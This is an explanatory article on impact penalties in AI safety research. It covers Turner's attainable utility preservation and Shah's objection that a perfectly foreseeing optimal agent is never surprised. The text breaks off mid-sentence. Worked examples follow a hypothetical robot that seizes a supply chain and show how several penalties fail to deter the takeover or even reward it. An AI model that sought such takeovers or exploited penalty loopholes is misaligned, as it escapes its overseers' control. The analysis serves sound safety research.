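# Can an optimal agent that foresees everything be affected by its environment? The argument and its consequences for impact penalties

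## Agents, values and penalties for side effects

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when its actions change the world too much. The penalty requires a definition of "change" that a computer can calculate. Under one definition, an event affects an agent when it changes how well the agent expects to be able to achieve its goals. Could anything affect an agent, in this sense, if it knew from the start everything that would ever happen to it? If not, would a penalty on such effects restrain it?

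Alex Turner proposed the definition in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of fifteen posts that he published online as TurnTrout and finished in early 2020. He was a graduate student at Oregon State University when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Rohin Shah raised the puzzle as an objection to Turner's approach. Shah was a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI when AI Impacts spoke to him for *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Victoria Krakovna criticised the version of the penalty that Turner designed for very capable agents. Her paper *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* covers closely related penalties.

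### States, rewards and values

The argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation. It takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a), and moves to a next state s′. In a deterministic environment, each action in each state leads to exactly one next state, while in other environments the state and action determine only the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

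Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

The value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on. The action value Q*(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, an online post that discusses Turner's penalty, describes Q as the expected future discounted utility under the optimal policy once the agent has taken the action.

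The Bellman equation ties the two together. In words, the value of a state is the best sum the agent can get by adding the reward for its next action to the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In symbols:

V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a), with Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V*(s′)]

E stands for the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. A deterministic environment has only one possible next state for each action, so the average drops out:

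V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γV*(s′) ]

For example, a robot two moves from a door gets a reward of 10 for the move that carries it through and nothing for any other move, and γ is 0.9. The value of being one move from the door is 10, so the value of being two moves away is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From two moves away, idling for a turn has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Walking has an action value of 9, so the robot walks.

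An agent with correct values never needs to look more than one step ahead, because the value of the next state already includes everything after it. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* describes this using attainable utility, which is how well an agent can achieve a given goal from its current state. When utility adds up step by step, the optimal action is the one with the highest attainable utility. In reinforcement learning, attainable utility is the value for a given goal, so it depends on both the goal and the state. The robot's position by the door is worth 9 to an agent that wants to go through and possibly nothing to one that wants to water the plants.

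### Choosing well and predicting well

An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, which it can do without knowing what will happen next. For example, a card player who makes the best play the odds allow on every hand is playing optimally but still does not know the next card. An agent can also predict accurately without acting optimally, like a driver who knows to the minute how long each road will take and chooses the slow one anyway.

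The agent in the opening question both chooses the best action and predicts every outcome correctly. People tend to confuse these abilities because they often occur together in a deterministic environment, where an agent that knows its state and the rules can compute the entire sequence of states that its policy will produce. Without that knowledge, the agent may be unable to predict what happens even though the environment is deterministic, just as a card player can't predict the next card from a shuffled deck even though the order is fixed.

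### Why designers want a penalty

The reward that designers write for a task omits most of what people care about. On AXRP, Turner gives the examples of instructing an agent to cross a room or make widgets, which include nothing about breaking things or interfering with other agents. The standard example in this literature is a vase in the path of a robot whose reward doesn't include the vase. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) explains that because objectives are hard to specify properly, some approaches make the agent weigh its side effects against an objective that its designers know is imperfect.

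Anything left out of the reward has a weight of exactly zero in the Bellman equation, unless it helps or hinders the task. An agent that maximises total reward will therefore give up any amount of it to finish one step sooner.

Adding the missing items to the objective one by one works poorly because nobody can list them all. A general penalty on change is meant to cover vases, carpets and bystanders without naming them. Turner described two hopes for such penalties to Filan. The modest one is that a robot could do its job in a place full of breakable things without breaking them. The ambitious one is that a system far more capable than people might still do something fairly good while changing the world little, even though nobody can write down an objective that captures every nuance.

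The opening post of the sequence, also titled *Reframing Impact*, argues for the ambitious hope by comparing impact measures with other safeguards. Quantilizers are agents that sample from the better plans in some base distribution instead of taking the best one. Somebody has to supply that distribution and know that it is safe to sample from, and if the agent is already powerful, a larger share of the plans in it could be catastrophic. Turner was excited about corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction, but he worried about an agent that moves so quickly that people lose the ability to correct it. He thought an impact measure might work "without assuming anything about the objective".

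By the time of the podcast he was less enthusiastic about this. Even if someone correctly built a knob for how much impact a system may have, he expected competition to lead firms to turn it up too far.

### The general form

Most impact penalties share one shape. The designer replaces the task reward with

R(s,a) − λ · d(result of a, baseline)

where d is a measure of difference, the baseline is the situation with which the agent compares the result of its action, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the difference counts.

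A setting from one of Turner's experiments can illustrate the effect of λ. An agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or it can take a slightly longer route. With invented numbers for the robot from the earlier example, the short route takes two moves and is worth 9, while the detour takes three and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Without a penalty, the robot takes the short route and leaves the box stuck in the corner.

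Now let d be 1 for shoving the box, 0.1 for the detour and 0 for standing still, and charge the penalty once, at the first move. Shoving the box is then worth 9 − λ, the detour 8.1 − 0.1λ, and standing still 0. The robot shoves the box if λ is below 1, takes the detour if λ is between 1 and 81, and stands still if λ is above 81.

The robot takes the detour over that wide range of λ because d differs between the two routes. If d gave both routes a difference of 1, no value of λ would produce the detour. The robot would shove the box up to λ = 9 and stand still beyond that. If d were zero for every route, the penalty would also be zero, and changing λ would have no effect.

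So the designer's main task is to choose the baseline and d. An obvious baseline is the previous state of the world, but then the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as rain on the doorstep, and may have a reason to prevent them. Another is the result of the no-op, written ∅, the action of doing nothing. Turner favours it because an agent that does nothing usually stays able to do the right thing later, once people have told it what that is.

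The measure d can be almost anything, such as the number of displaced objects or the number of states of the world that the agent can no longer reach. In a comment under Turner's opening post, a reader describes a more abstract measure. Its baseline is a distribution over plans that people might follow if they had no AI, such as policies for trading on the stock market, and it measures the largest factor by which the AI makes any one plan more likely. If no plan becomes more than twice as likely, the AI has exerted at most one bit of optimisation. Turner's own penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares the agent's ability to achieve various other goals after an action with its ability after doing nothing.

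### When something matters to an agent

AUP is based on a theory of what impact is. Turner thought that earlier work should have started with the agent instead of with changes in the world, such as broken vases. A traffic jam matters a great deal to a commuter who is late and hardly at all to anyone else. Turner (2019) adds in *Deducing Impact* that impact is relative to what the agent expected. News that the sun will not explode would be enormous to people who had grown up expecting it to, but would mean nothing to everyone else because they already expected it not to.

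He answered in his next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, that a thing matters to an agent when it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. In the comments, he said more exactly that people feel impacted when they change their *beliefs* about how well they can get what they want.

Losing the ability to reach a goal is not quite the same as feeling a setback. In one of the post's examples, a player in a maze wants to reach a grey tile and then loses the way to it. The player's ability to reach the tile drops when the route closes, but the player feels a setback only when they understand the maze well enough to see what has happened. A reader objected that someone with no idea how the maze works never expected to reach the tile, and so has lost nothing that they knew of. Turner agreed that the criticism was fair and admitted that he had left out the rule that the tile was reachable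 at the start.

The same reader raised another objection to the definition. When a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go, the driver's whole plan changes, yet no address is better or worse than another. Turner answered that the driver has learned something but isn't affected, because the driver can do exactly as well as before. The reader replied, correctly, that looking only at "how well" the driver can do reduces impact to a single number. Turner granted that one could study how much the policy changes instead, but he was interested in V*.

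Another commenter imagined a distant planet where joy and suffering cancel out exactly, and which then explodes. By construction, the news changes neither anyone's expected utility nor their best action. The commenter still felt that it was a big deal, but Turner did not. Such disputes come down to introspection, and Turner's evidence was that the intuitions had held for about twenty people to whom he had shown the first part of the sequence. That is weak evidence for a claim about human feeling in general, but the puzzle about the all-knowing agent does not depend on that claim because it follows from the definition alone.

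Turner told a reader that, in giving this definition, he was "only thinking descriptively right now". According to the notes to the opening post, the first part of the sequence does not discuss what to implement. It covers why some things seem like big deals. Later parts cover why capable AI systems have incentives to affect people catastrophically, and how to build systems without those incentives. Turner conceded that his central claim, that things matter to someone when they bear on what that person wants, was a tautology. He thought it worth stating because almost nobody who wrote about impact measures had started from it.

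Even if this description is right, it may not work as a design for a penalty. A designer has to decide whose ability counts (the robot's or that of the people around it), whose estimate of that ability to use, and what to compare it with. The description works for people partly because they are often surprised. In the later posts, Turner proposed an informal design aim, conceptual AUP, which says that an agent should pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Shah replied in early 2020 that if "more able" has the meaning the sequence gave it, a perfectly optimal agent in a deterministic world never becomes more able to do anything, so the penalty is always zero.

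## Why nothing surprises an optimal agent in a deterministic world

Shah made this objection in a comment on one of Turner's posts and again in his newsletter. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An event affects an agent only if it changes the agent's belief about how much reward it can collect.
2. That belief changes only when something happens that the agent did not fully predict.
3. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly optimal agent predicts everything that happens while it follows its optimal policy.
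4. So the agent's belief never changes while it follows that policy.
5. So nothing affects the agent, and a penalty in proportion to such effects is always zero.

Premise 1 is Turner's definition, which Shah adopted unchanged. Premise 2 fits ordinary experience. In the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader mentioned Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The reader thought that if Cassandra is frustrated, it is because she can change so little, not because of bad news, which she already knew.

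Premise 3 requires the agent to predict accurately as well as choose optimally, so it can fail if the world is random or if the agent doesn't know enough to predict it. Shah made this requirement explicit later in the same exchange, when he described an optimal agent with perfect beliefs about what the world will do. Such an agent must know which state it is in, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplifying assumption. Agents generally receive only observations, but researchers often assume that each observation reveals the whole state.

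When Shah raised the objection, he said he did not expect anyone to build a perfectly optimal agent. But the ambitious hope was that impact penalties would restrain systems far more capable than people. A penalty that works only because the agent makes forecasting mistakes will get weaker as the agent gets better at forecasting.

### The proof

The size of a surprise has a standard measure in reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error:

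δ = R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Before the move, the agent expects a total of V(s). After it, the agent has received the reward R(s,a) and expects V(s′) from the next state, discounted by one step. The error δ is the new total minus the old one. Turner identified the feeling of impact with δ.

Learning algorithms use the error to correct their value estimates. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how value-based methods train a neural network by minimising the square of an error of this kind. When the values are correct and the agent acts on them in a deterministic world, the error is zero and the network needs no correction.

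The proof takes one line. In a deterministic environment, the Bellman equation for the optimal action a* reads V*(s) = R(s,a*) + γV*(s′). Moving V*(s) to the other side gives

R(s,a*) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = 0

The left side is the temporal-difference error. The agent then acts optimally from s′, so the same equation holds at every later step. It holds however much the action changes the world, because the derivation doesn't depend on the size of the change.

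For any other action, the error is Q*(s,a) − V*(s). This cannot be positive, because V*(s) is the largest action value available in s. In a deterministic world, an agent with correct values therefore never does better than it predicted, and it does worse only when it chooses a suboptimal action.

### A robot that seizes the supply chain

Suppose a robot starts in state S, where it has three options. It can work, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it in S. It can do nothing, which earns 0 and also leaves it in S. Or it can seize the supply chain, which earns 0 and moves it irreversibly to state C. In C, acting earns 3 per step and doing nothing earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

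The value of C is the sum of 3 now, 0.9 × 3 a step later, and so on:

V*(C) = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

A robot that works in S forever collects 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that seizes the supply chain collects nothing on that move and then receives the value of C, discounted by one step, for a total of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Seizing is therefore optimal, and V*(S) = 27. The other action values follow from these two numbers.

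| State and action | Reward | Next state | Action value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, work | 1 | S | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 | −1.7 |
| S, do nothing | 0 | S | 0 + 0.9 × 27 = 24.3 | −2.7 |
| S, seize | 0 | C | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0 |
| C, act | 3 | C | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 0 |
| C, do nothing | 0 | C | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | −3 |

The seizure is the only irreversible event in this world and the one a designer would most want to prevent. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 30 − 27 = 0, because the robot's estimate of 27 already included the seizure before the robot had done anything.

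### Three measures of change

In Shah's argument, "how well the agent can do" means the reward over the agent's whole life. The robot's value does rise from 27 to 30, but that value counts only the reward still to come.

The temporal-difference error compares two forecasts of the same total reward, one made before the move and one made after it. It is zero along the optimal path.

The running total is the reward collected so far plus the reward still expected, all discounted back to the start. The robot's running total stays at 27:

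| Moment | Collected so far | Still expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in S | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| After seizing | 0 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 27 |
| After one step of acting in C | 2.7 | 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 | 27 |
| After two steps of acting in C | 5.13 | 0.729 × 30 = 21.87 | 27 |

Each step changes the running total by that step's error, discounted back to the start, so the total stays constant exactly when every error is zero. If the robot works for one step and then seizes the supply chain, its total drops from 27 to 25.3 on the first step and stays there.

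The raw difference V*(s′) − V*(s) compares the reward still to come from two different moments. Along the optimal path, substituting the Bellman equation for V*(s) gives

V*(s′) − V*(s) = −R(s,a) + (1 − γ)V*(s′)

For the seizure this is 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3, which matches 30 − 27.

In another comment, Shah read Turner's definition as the raw difference and wrote that, for an optimal agent, it equals the reward just received. That has the wrong sign and omits a term. Without discounting (γ = 1), the omitted term is zero. A worker due one last payment of 100 expects 100 before payday and nothing after it, so the difference is −100. Shah's own explanation was that the agent will not get that reward again, which is a reason for the value to fall.

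The term (1 − γ)V*(s′) appears because every later reward is now one step closer. The robot that walks to a door for a reward of 10 illustrates both terms. Its value rises from 9 to 10 when it takes the first step, although it has earned nothing, and falls from 10 to 0 when it goes through the door and collects its reward.

In the same comment, Shah added that if impact means the change in expected reward over all time, including past rewards, then an optimal agent's impact is always zero. This statement is correct and is the one the argument relies on, so his slip does not affect the conclusion.

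The slip matters to a designer who wants to penalize the raw difference. Shah's formula gives 0 for the seizure, because seizing earns no immediate reward, but the actual difference is 3. For working, the difference is 27 − 27 = 0. If the designer fixes these values in advance and subtracts λ times any rise, seizing is worth 27 − 3λ and working forever is still worth 10. The robot therefore keeps working if λ is above 17/3, about 5.7.

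This success depends largely on the example. The other robot would get the same penalty for walking towards its door. The 3 also has little to do with how much the robot gains from the takeover. V*(S) is lower than V*(C) only because the robot in S still has to spend one move on seizing, and so loses one step of income at 3. The takeover earns 27 − 10 = 17 more than honest work, and the raw difference would still be 3 if honest work earned nothing. Krakovna objected to the previous state as a baseline for other reasons.

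### Penalizing the size of the error

Suppose the designer follows Turner's definition literally and subtracts λ times the size of the temporal-difference error, using the values in the first table. The seizure has an error of 0 and costs the robot nothing. Honest work has an error of

1 + 0.9 × 27 − 27 = −1.7

so it costs 1.7λ at every step. With λ = 1, each step of work is worth 1 − 1.7 = −0.7, and a lifetime of work falls in value from 10 to −7. Seizing is still worth 27. The penalty has doubled the advantage of the takeover from 17 to 34.

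The result does not depend on the numbers. Let G be the discounted reward that the robot actually collects from its starting state s₀. The running total begins at V*(s₀) and ends at G, so the discounted errors along the way add up to G − V*(s₀). None of the errors is positive, so the sizes of the errors add up to V*(s₀) − G. Subtracting λ times this from the robot's reward gives

G − λ(V*(s₀) − G) = (1 + λ)G − λV*(s₀)

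The last term is the same whatever the robot does, so the penalized robot maximises its original objective multiplied by 1 + λ. The penalty grows as the robot falls further short of the best plan, which here is the takeover.

A perfect optimiser behaves the same with or without this penalty, because multiplying every total by a positive number doesn't change their order. But an imperfect one may behave worse. If a robot sometimes picks an inferior action, but does so less often when the gap between totals is large, the penalty makes it more likely to seize the supply chain.

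Keeping the sign of the error does not help. If the designer subtracts λδ, so that negative errors give the robot a bonus, the objective becomes (1 − λ)G plus a constant. When λ is below 1, the robot ranks its plans as before. When λ equals 1, every plan is worth 27, including doing nothing forever. When λ is above 1, the robot tries to minimize G.

### Whose values the penalty uses

These calculations took the values from the task reward R. But a robot that is optimal for a penalized reward follows the best plan for that reward, which may differ from the best plan for R. The proof gives zero error only when the values belong to the plan the agent follows.

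The charge on rises in value shows how much the two can differ. With λ = 6, the robot works forever. It forecasts a task reward of 10, so each step of work has an error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 by its own forecast. The error is −1.7 per step by the optimal values for R, because those values include a takeover that this robot will never carry out. Both figures are correct, but the first is based on the task reward the robot will collect and the second on the most it could collect.

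One might therefore measure the error against the robot's own forecast, updated to match the plan it has adopted. A robot that plans to work then expects 10, one that plans to seize the supply chain expects 27, and both have zero error at every step. Neither plan incurs a penalty, so the robot picks the one worth 27.

At this point, the argument no longer requires the agent to be optimal. If an agent follows a fixed plan in a deterministic world and correctly foresees the results, its forecast never changes, even if the plan is bad. A driver who knowingly takes the slow road, for example, is not surprised to arrive late. Optimality matters in Shah's version because it uses optimal values, which are the agent's true prospects only if the agent acts optimally.

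The values used to compute the error might instead belong to another person, to another goal, or to a forecast that leaves out some of what the robot knows. The Bellman equation for those values need not hold along the robot's path, so the error can differ from zero. Whether penalising the error would then change the robot's behaviour also depends on the form of the penalty.

### Why a signed penalty cancels out

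To penalize the robot whenever its prospects improve, a designer could drop the reward from the temporal-difference error and use only the change in discounted value, λ(γV(s′) − V(s)), as the penalty. A theorem from 1999 shows that this does not change which plan is best.

The theorem comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Careless additions can backfire. If an agent gets a bonus for every step towards its goal and pays nothing for steps away, it may do best by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that are safe. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and pays the agent for differences in potential:

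F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The policies that were optimal without F are then exactly the policies that are optimal with it.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Over the first three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions.

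The signed penalty is the case Φ = −λV. With λ = 10 and the robot's optimal values, staying in S brings an adjustment of −10 × (0.9 × 27 − 27) = +27 a step, which raises the reward for working from 1 to 28. Staying in C brings an adjustment of −10 × (0.9 × 30 − 30) = +30 a step, which raises the reward for acting there from 3 to 33. The seizure itself brings no adjustment. A lifetime of work is therefore worth 28 / 0.1 = 280, while seizing is worth 0.9 × 33 / 0.1 = 297. The gap is 17, as it was without the penalty, because both totals have gone up by λV*(S) = 270.

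If a task stops after a finite number of steps, the potential of every terminal state must also be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent ends up. A designer who kept the values 27 and 30 after the last step would give the robot a final penalty of 27λγᵀ for ending in S and 30λγᵀ for ending in C. This could discourage the takeover, but only because the values are wrong. No reward follows the end of a task, so the correct value of a terminal state is zero, which satisfies the condition.

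The penalty also fails when the values change during training. Adamczyk and colleagues studied a potential equal to a constant η times the agent's current estimate of each state's value, recomputed as the agent learns. They wanted faster learning, but their theorem also allows η to be negative, which gives a penalty on the agent's value estimates with λ = −η. The value estimates then depend on a penalty that is calculated from them, but they still converge for any η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

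For η = −0.5, the theorem's formula doubles the values, to 54 in S and 60 in C. The action values in S become 54 for seizing, 52.3 for working and 51.3 for doing nothing. Each is 27 higher than before, so seizing stays 1.7 ahead of working.

A signed penalty can still affect a robot while it is learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its action values. For the supply-chain robot, the penalty is equivalent to starting with estimates that are 27λ lower in S and 30λ lower in C, so the robot might be slower to discover that seizing is worthwhile. This effect disappears once the robot has learned the correct values.

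Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, shaping by a potential is the only change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, that is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only addition to the reward with this guarantee when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that different actions can lead to the different next states that remain. So any other kind of added penalty changes the best plan for some combination of task and environment, though not necessarily for the better or in the environment the designer cares about. In the deterministic case, the penalty on the size of the error amounted to rescaling the reward and adding shaping, so it left the order of the plans unchanged.

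The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as how well a bystander can achieve their goals or how well the robot could water plants. A signed penalty of the form λ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) cancels out for any such Φ, so taking the values from someone else is not enough to make the penalty work. The designer also has to prevent the cancellation, for instance by penalizing rises without rewarding falls, or by comparing each action with the no-op instead of with the previous state.

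## Random outcomes and incomplete knowledge

The proof that nothing surprises the supply-chain robot assumes that the world has no randomness and that the robot knows it completely. Real machines face random events and have incomplete knowledge. If the takeover can fail, or if the robot can't tell whether it will work, the robot's estimate changes, and a penalty on such changes is no longer zero.

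### Surprises that average to zero

Turner replied to Shah that randomness does not solve the definition's problem. He granted that even an omniscient agent may face random events, so its estimates will fluctuate. But if the agent is optimal, its good and bad surprises cancel on average, which Turner called conservation of expected attainable utility. Shah strongly agreed, and said he had used the deterministic case only because it makes the point easiest to understand.

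The result follows from the law of total expectation, which says that if you average a quantity within each possible case and then average over the cases by their probabilities, you get the overall average. Let G be the total discounted reward over the agent's life, and let Iₜ be everything the agent knows at step t. Its forecast at that step is Mₜ = E[G | Iₜ]. Averaging the next forecast over everything the agent might learn in between gives

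E[Mₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[G | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[G | Iₜ] = Mₜ

So the agent's best guess about its next forecast is its present forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The Bellman equation gives the same result for each step. For the optimal action a*, V*(s) = R(s,a*) + γE[V*(s′)], so the temporal-difference error has a mean of zero.

Conservation of expected evidence, a better-known rule about beliefs, is a special case. Let G be 1 if some hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so that the forecast of G is the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an infection. A test has a 40% chance of coming back positive, and a positive result would raise her estimate to 60%. A negative result must then lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, her estimate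 should already have been higher.

### A takeover that might fail

Suppose that seizing the supply chain succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot with nothing, now or later. Success is still worth 30 from the next step on. The value of trying is

0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0) = 21.6

This is more than the 10 from honest work, so V*(S) = 21.6. If the seizure succeeds, the surprise is 0.9 × 30 − 21.6 = +5.4. If it fails, the surprise is 0 − 21.6 = −21.6. The mean surprise is 0.8 × 5.4 − 0.2 × 21.6 = 0, as Turner's argument requires.

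A penalty on the signed surprise still only rescales the robot's objective, because the discounted errors add up to G − V*(S) in every run.

The absolute surprise, however, has a mean of 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 21.6 = 8.64, so a penalty of λ per unit makes the gamble less attractive. But if the designer computes surprise from the optimal values for the task, the penalty also applies to honest work, which falls short of the robot's best prospects by 21.6 − 10 = 11.6. The gamble is then worth 21.6 − 8.64λ and a lifetime of honest work 10 − 11.6λ, so the robot gambles however large λ is.

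The robot might also be able to spend three steps preparing, earning nothing, after which the seizure is certain to succeed. That plan is worth 0.9³ × 27 = 19.68, less than the 21.6 from gambling at once, so without a penalty the robot would gamble. Choosing to prepare produces one surprise of 19.68 − 21.6 = −1.92 and no surprises after that.

| Plan | Expected reward | Mean absolute surprise | Worth when λ = 1 |
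|---|---|---|---|
| Seize at once | 21.6 | 8.64 | 12.96 |
| Prepare, then seize | 19.68 | 1.92 | 17.77 |
| Work forever | 10 | 11.6 | −1.6 |

When λ is above about 0.29, the penalty leads the robot to prepare, which raises its takeover's chance of success from 80% to 100%.

The designer could instead measure surprise against the robot's own forecast for whatever plan it has adopted. Honest work would then incur no penalty, and if the gamble were the only way to seize the supply chain, a λ above 1.34 would keep the robot at work. But the prepared takeover also incurs no penalty, and its payoff of 19.68 still exceeds the 10 from honest work. This penalty therefore restrains the robot only while it has no worthwhile way to make its takeover reliable.

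A penalty on absolute surprise also applies to luck that has nothing to do with takeovers. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, depending on a customer's mood. The average reward is still 1, but each step now brings a surprise of +1 or −1, even relative to the robot's own forecast. With λ = 1, the job is worth 10 − 10 = 0. The robot could recover the full 10 by making the customer predictable, so the penalty creates an incentive that few designers would want.

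### Learning how the world works

Uncertainty can also come from incomplete knowledge. Suppose the world is deterministic and the seizure either always works or always fails, but the robot doesn't know which. If the robot is a Bayesian learner, it assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and updates them by the rules of probability. It might give 0.8 to the world in which the seizure works. If it tries the seizure at once, its surprise is again +5.4 if the seizure works and −21.6 if it fails. The definition of impact depends on the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't matter whether the 0.8 describes chance in the world or the robot's ignorance of it.

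Unlike a coin toss, however, ignorance can be reduced before the robot acts. Let the robot inspect the supply chain while it works, earning its usual 1 and finding out by the next step whether a seizure would succeed. If so, it will seize, which is worth 27. If not, it will work forever, which is worth 10. Inspecting is worth

1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 10) = 22.24

which is better than gambling. Good news brings a surprise of 1 + 0.9 × 27 − 22.24 = +3.06 and bad news one of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 22.24 = −12.24. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel. After good news, the robot seizes the supply chain and its estimate doesn't move at all. By this definition all of the impact happened during the inspection, when nothing in the world had changed except what the robot knew.

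So a learner's estimates change, but the learner can't expect them to change in a particular direction. This holds under two conditions.

An agent's surprises average to zero under its own probabilities, but not necessarily under an observer's or in practice. An engineer who knows that the takeover works can predict that the robot's estimate will rise. Suppose the robot keeps assigning a probability of 0.8 to takeovers that work only half the time. Each success raises its estimate by 5.4 and each failure lowers it by 21.6, so its average surprise is 0.5 × 5.4 − 0.5 × 21.6 = −8.1. Surprises average to zero in practice only for a well-calibrated agent, whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time.

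The other is that the agent allows for what it will learn. Suppose someone hands the robot a free inspection report just as it is about to gamble. Its estimate goes from 21.6 to either 27 or 10, with an average of 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 10 = 23.6. The estimate rises by a predictable 2 on average because the robot had planned as if no report would come. A robot that expected the report would have started from 23.6.

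### Surprised by its own reasoning

An agent can know a deterministic world's rules and current state and still not know what will happen, because it hasn't finished the calculation. When a chess player sees a forced win after ten minutes' thought, her estimate of her chances jumps even though she has received no new information about the board.

The same thing could happen to the supply-chain robot in the original deterministic world. Suppose its search through possible plans has found only honest work, so it expects a total of 10. After more computation it finds the seizure and expects 27, a surprise of +17 without any new observation. Shah's second premise, that beliefs change only when something happens that the agent did not fully predict, still holds if the result of a calculation counts as something that happens. His third premise, that an optimal agent in a deterministic world predicts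 everything, is false for any agent that can't complete the calculation.

The law of total expectation gives no guarantee about such jumps. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it does not cover a robot that is unsure of a sum it could in principle work out. The robot's errors may well be biased in one direction. If its estimate is the value of the best plan it has found so far, and it evaluates each plan correctly, then further search can raise the estimate but never lower it. A sensible robot would notice this tendency and raise its estimate in advance, but it would still not know by how much.

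This kind of surprise is a poor basis for a penalty. The robot is penalized 17λ when it thinks of the takeover, before it has done any harm. Its forecast is then 27, so carrying out the plan causes no further surprise. Going back to honest work would bring another penalty of 17λ, because the outcome would fall short of the forecast. A robot that could foresee the penalty might avoid thinking about new plans, but then it would also miss harmless ones, such as a quicker way to stack boxes.

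### Agents inside the world they predict

More computing power would help with chess, but it wouldn't remove every limit on prediction. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), a podcast interview, Shah explained that the standard theory of reinforcement learning treats the environment like a video game, with the agent outside it. The agent can then be bigger than the game, as a person is bigger than tic-tac-toe and can work through every possible match. A person can't do this for the Earth, because the Earth includes that person and nobody can hold a perfect model of themselves inside themselves. Researchers call an agent that is part of its environment an embedded agent.

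In his exchange with Turner, Shah suggested that anyone who wanted a neat formal account of power could study several agents together. An agent in that setting can't be larger than its environment, so it can't have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

Exact prediction can be impossible when two agents try to predict each other. For example, a robot wants to enter a warehouse on whichever of two nights the guard is away, and the guard wants to be there on whichever night the robot comes. If both predicted correctly, the guard would be both away and present on the night the robot came, which is impossible. At least one of them must be wrong or unsure, even if both are deterministic machines.

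This supports Shah's point about foresight better than his point about calibration. If the robot and the guard each choose by tossing a coin, each can correctly give the other's choice a probability of one half, so their beliefs are calibrated and their surprises average to zero. Embedded agents might also be calibrated about broad questions without knowing the details. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that an agent might use a hierarchical model, fuzzy at the top and precise wherever the agent focuses, though he was not sure this would be enough.

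Turner's description of impact has the same gap. It requires people to have reasonable beliefs about what they will do later and how the world will influence those decisions. He said nobody knew how to formalise such reasoning, and he left it as a black box.

### How much an optimal policy reveals

If an embedded agent cannot foresee everything, does it need to come close in order to act optimally? In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measured how much an observer learns about an environment from being told which policy is optimal there.

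The environment has n states, with m actions available in each. The observer starts with a uniform prior over the transition probabilities, so no set of probabilities is favoured over any other. The agent sees the state exactly, and its policy is deterministic and has no memory. Each policy is therefore a list of one action per state, and there are mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and must differ between at least two states.

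The proof has two main steps. Harwood and colleagues show that exactly one policy is optimal in almost every environment. They then show that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. If you swap the effects of two actions in some state, a policy that used one of them turns into a policy that uses the other, and the swap leaves the volume of the set of environments unchanged. Learning which policy is optimal therefore picks out one of mⁿ equal parts, and this conveys

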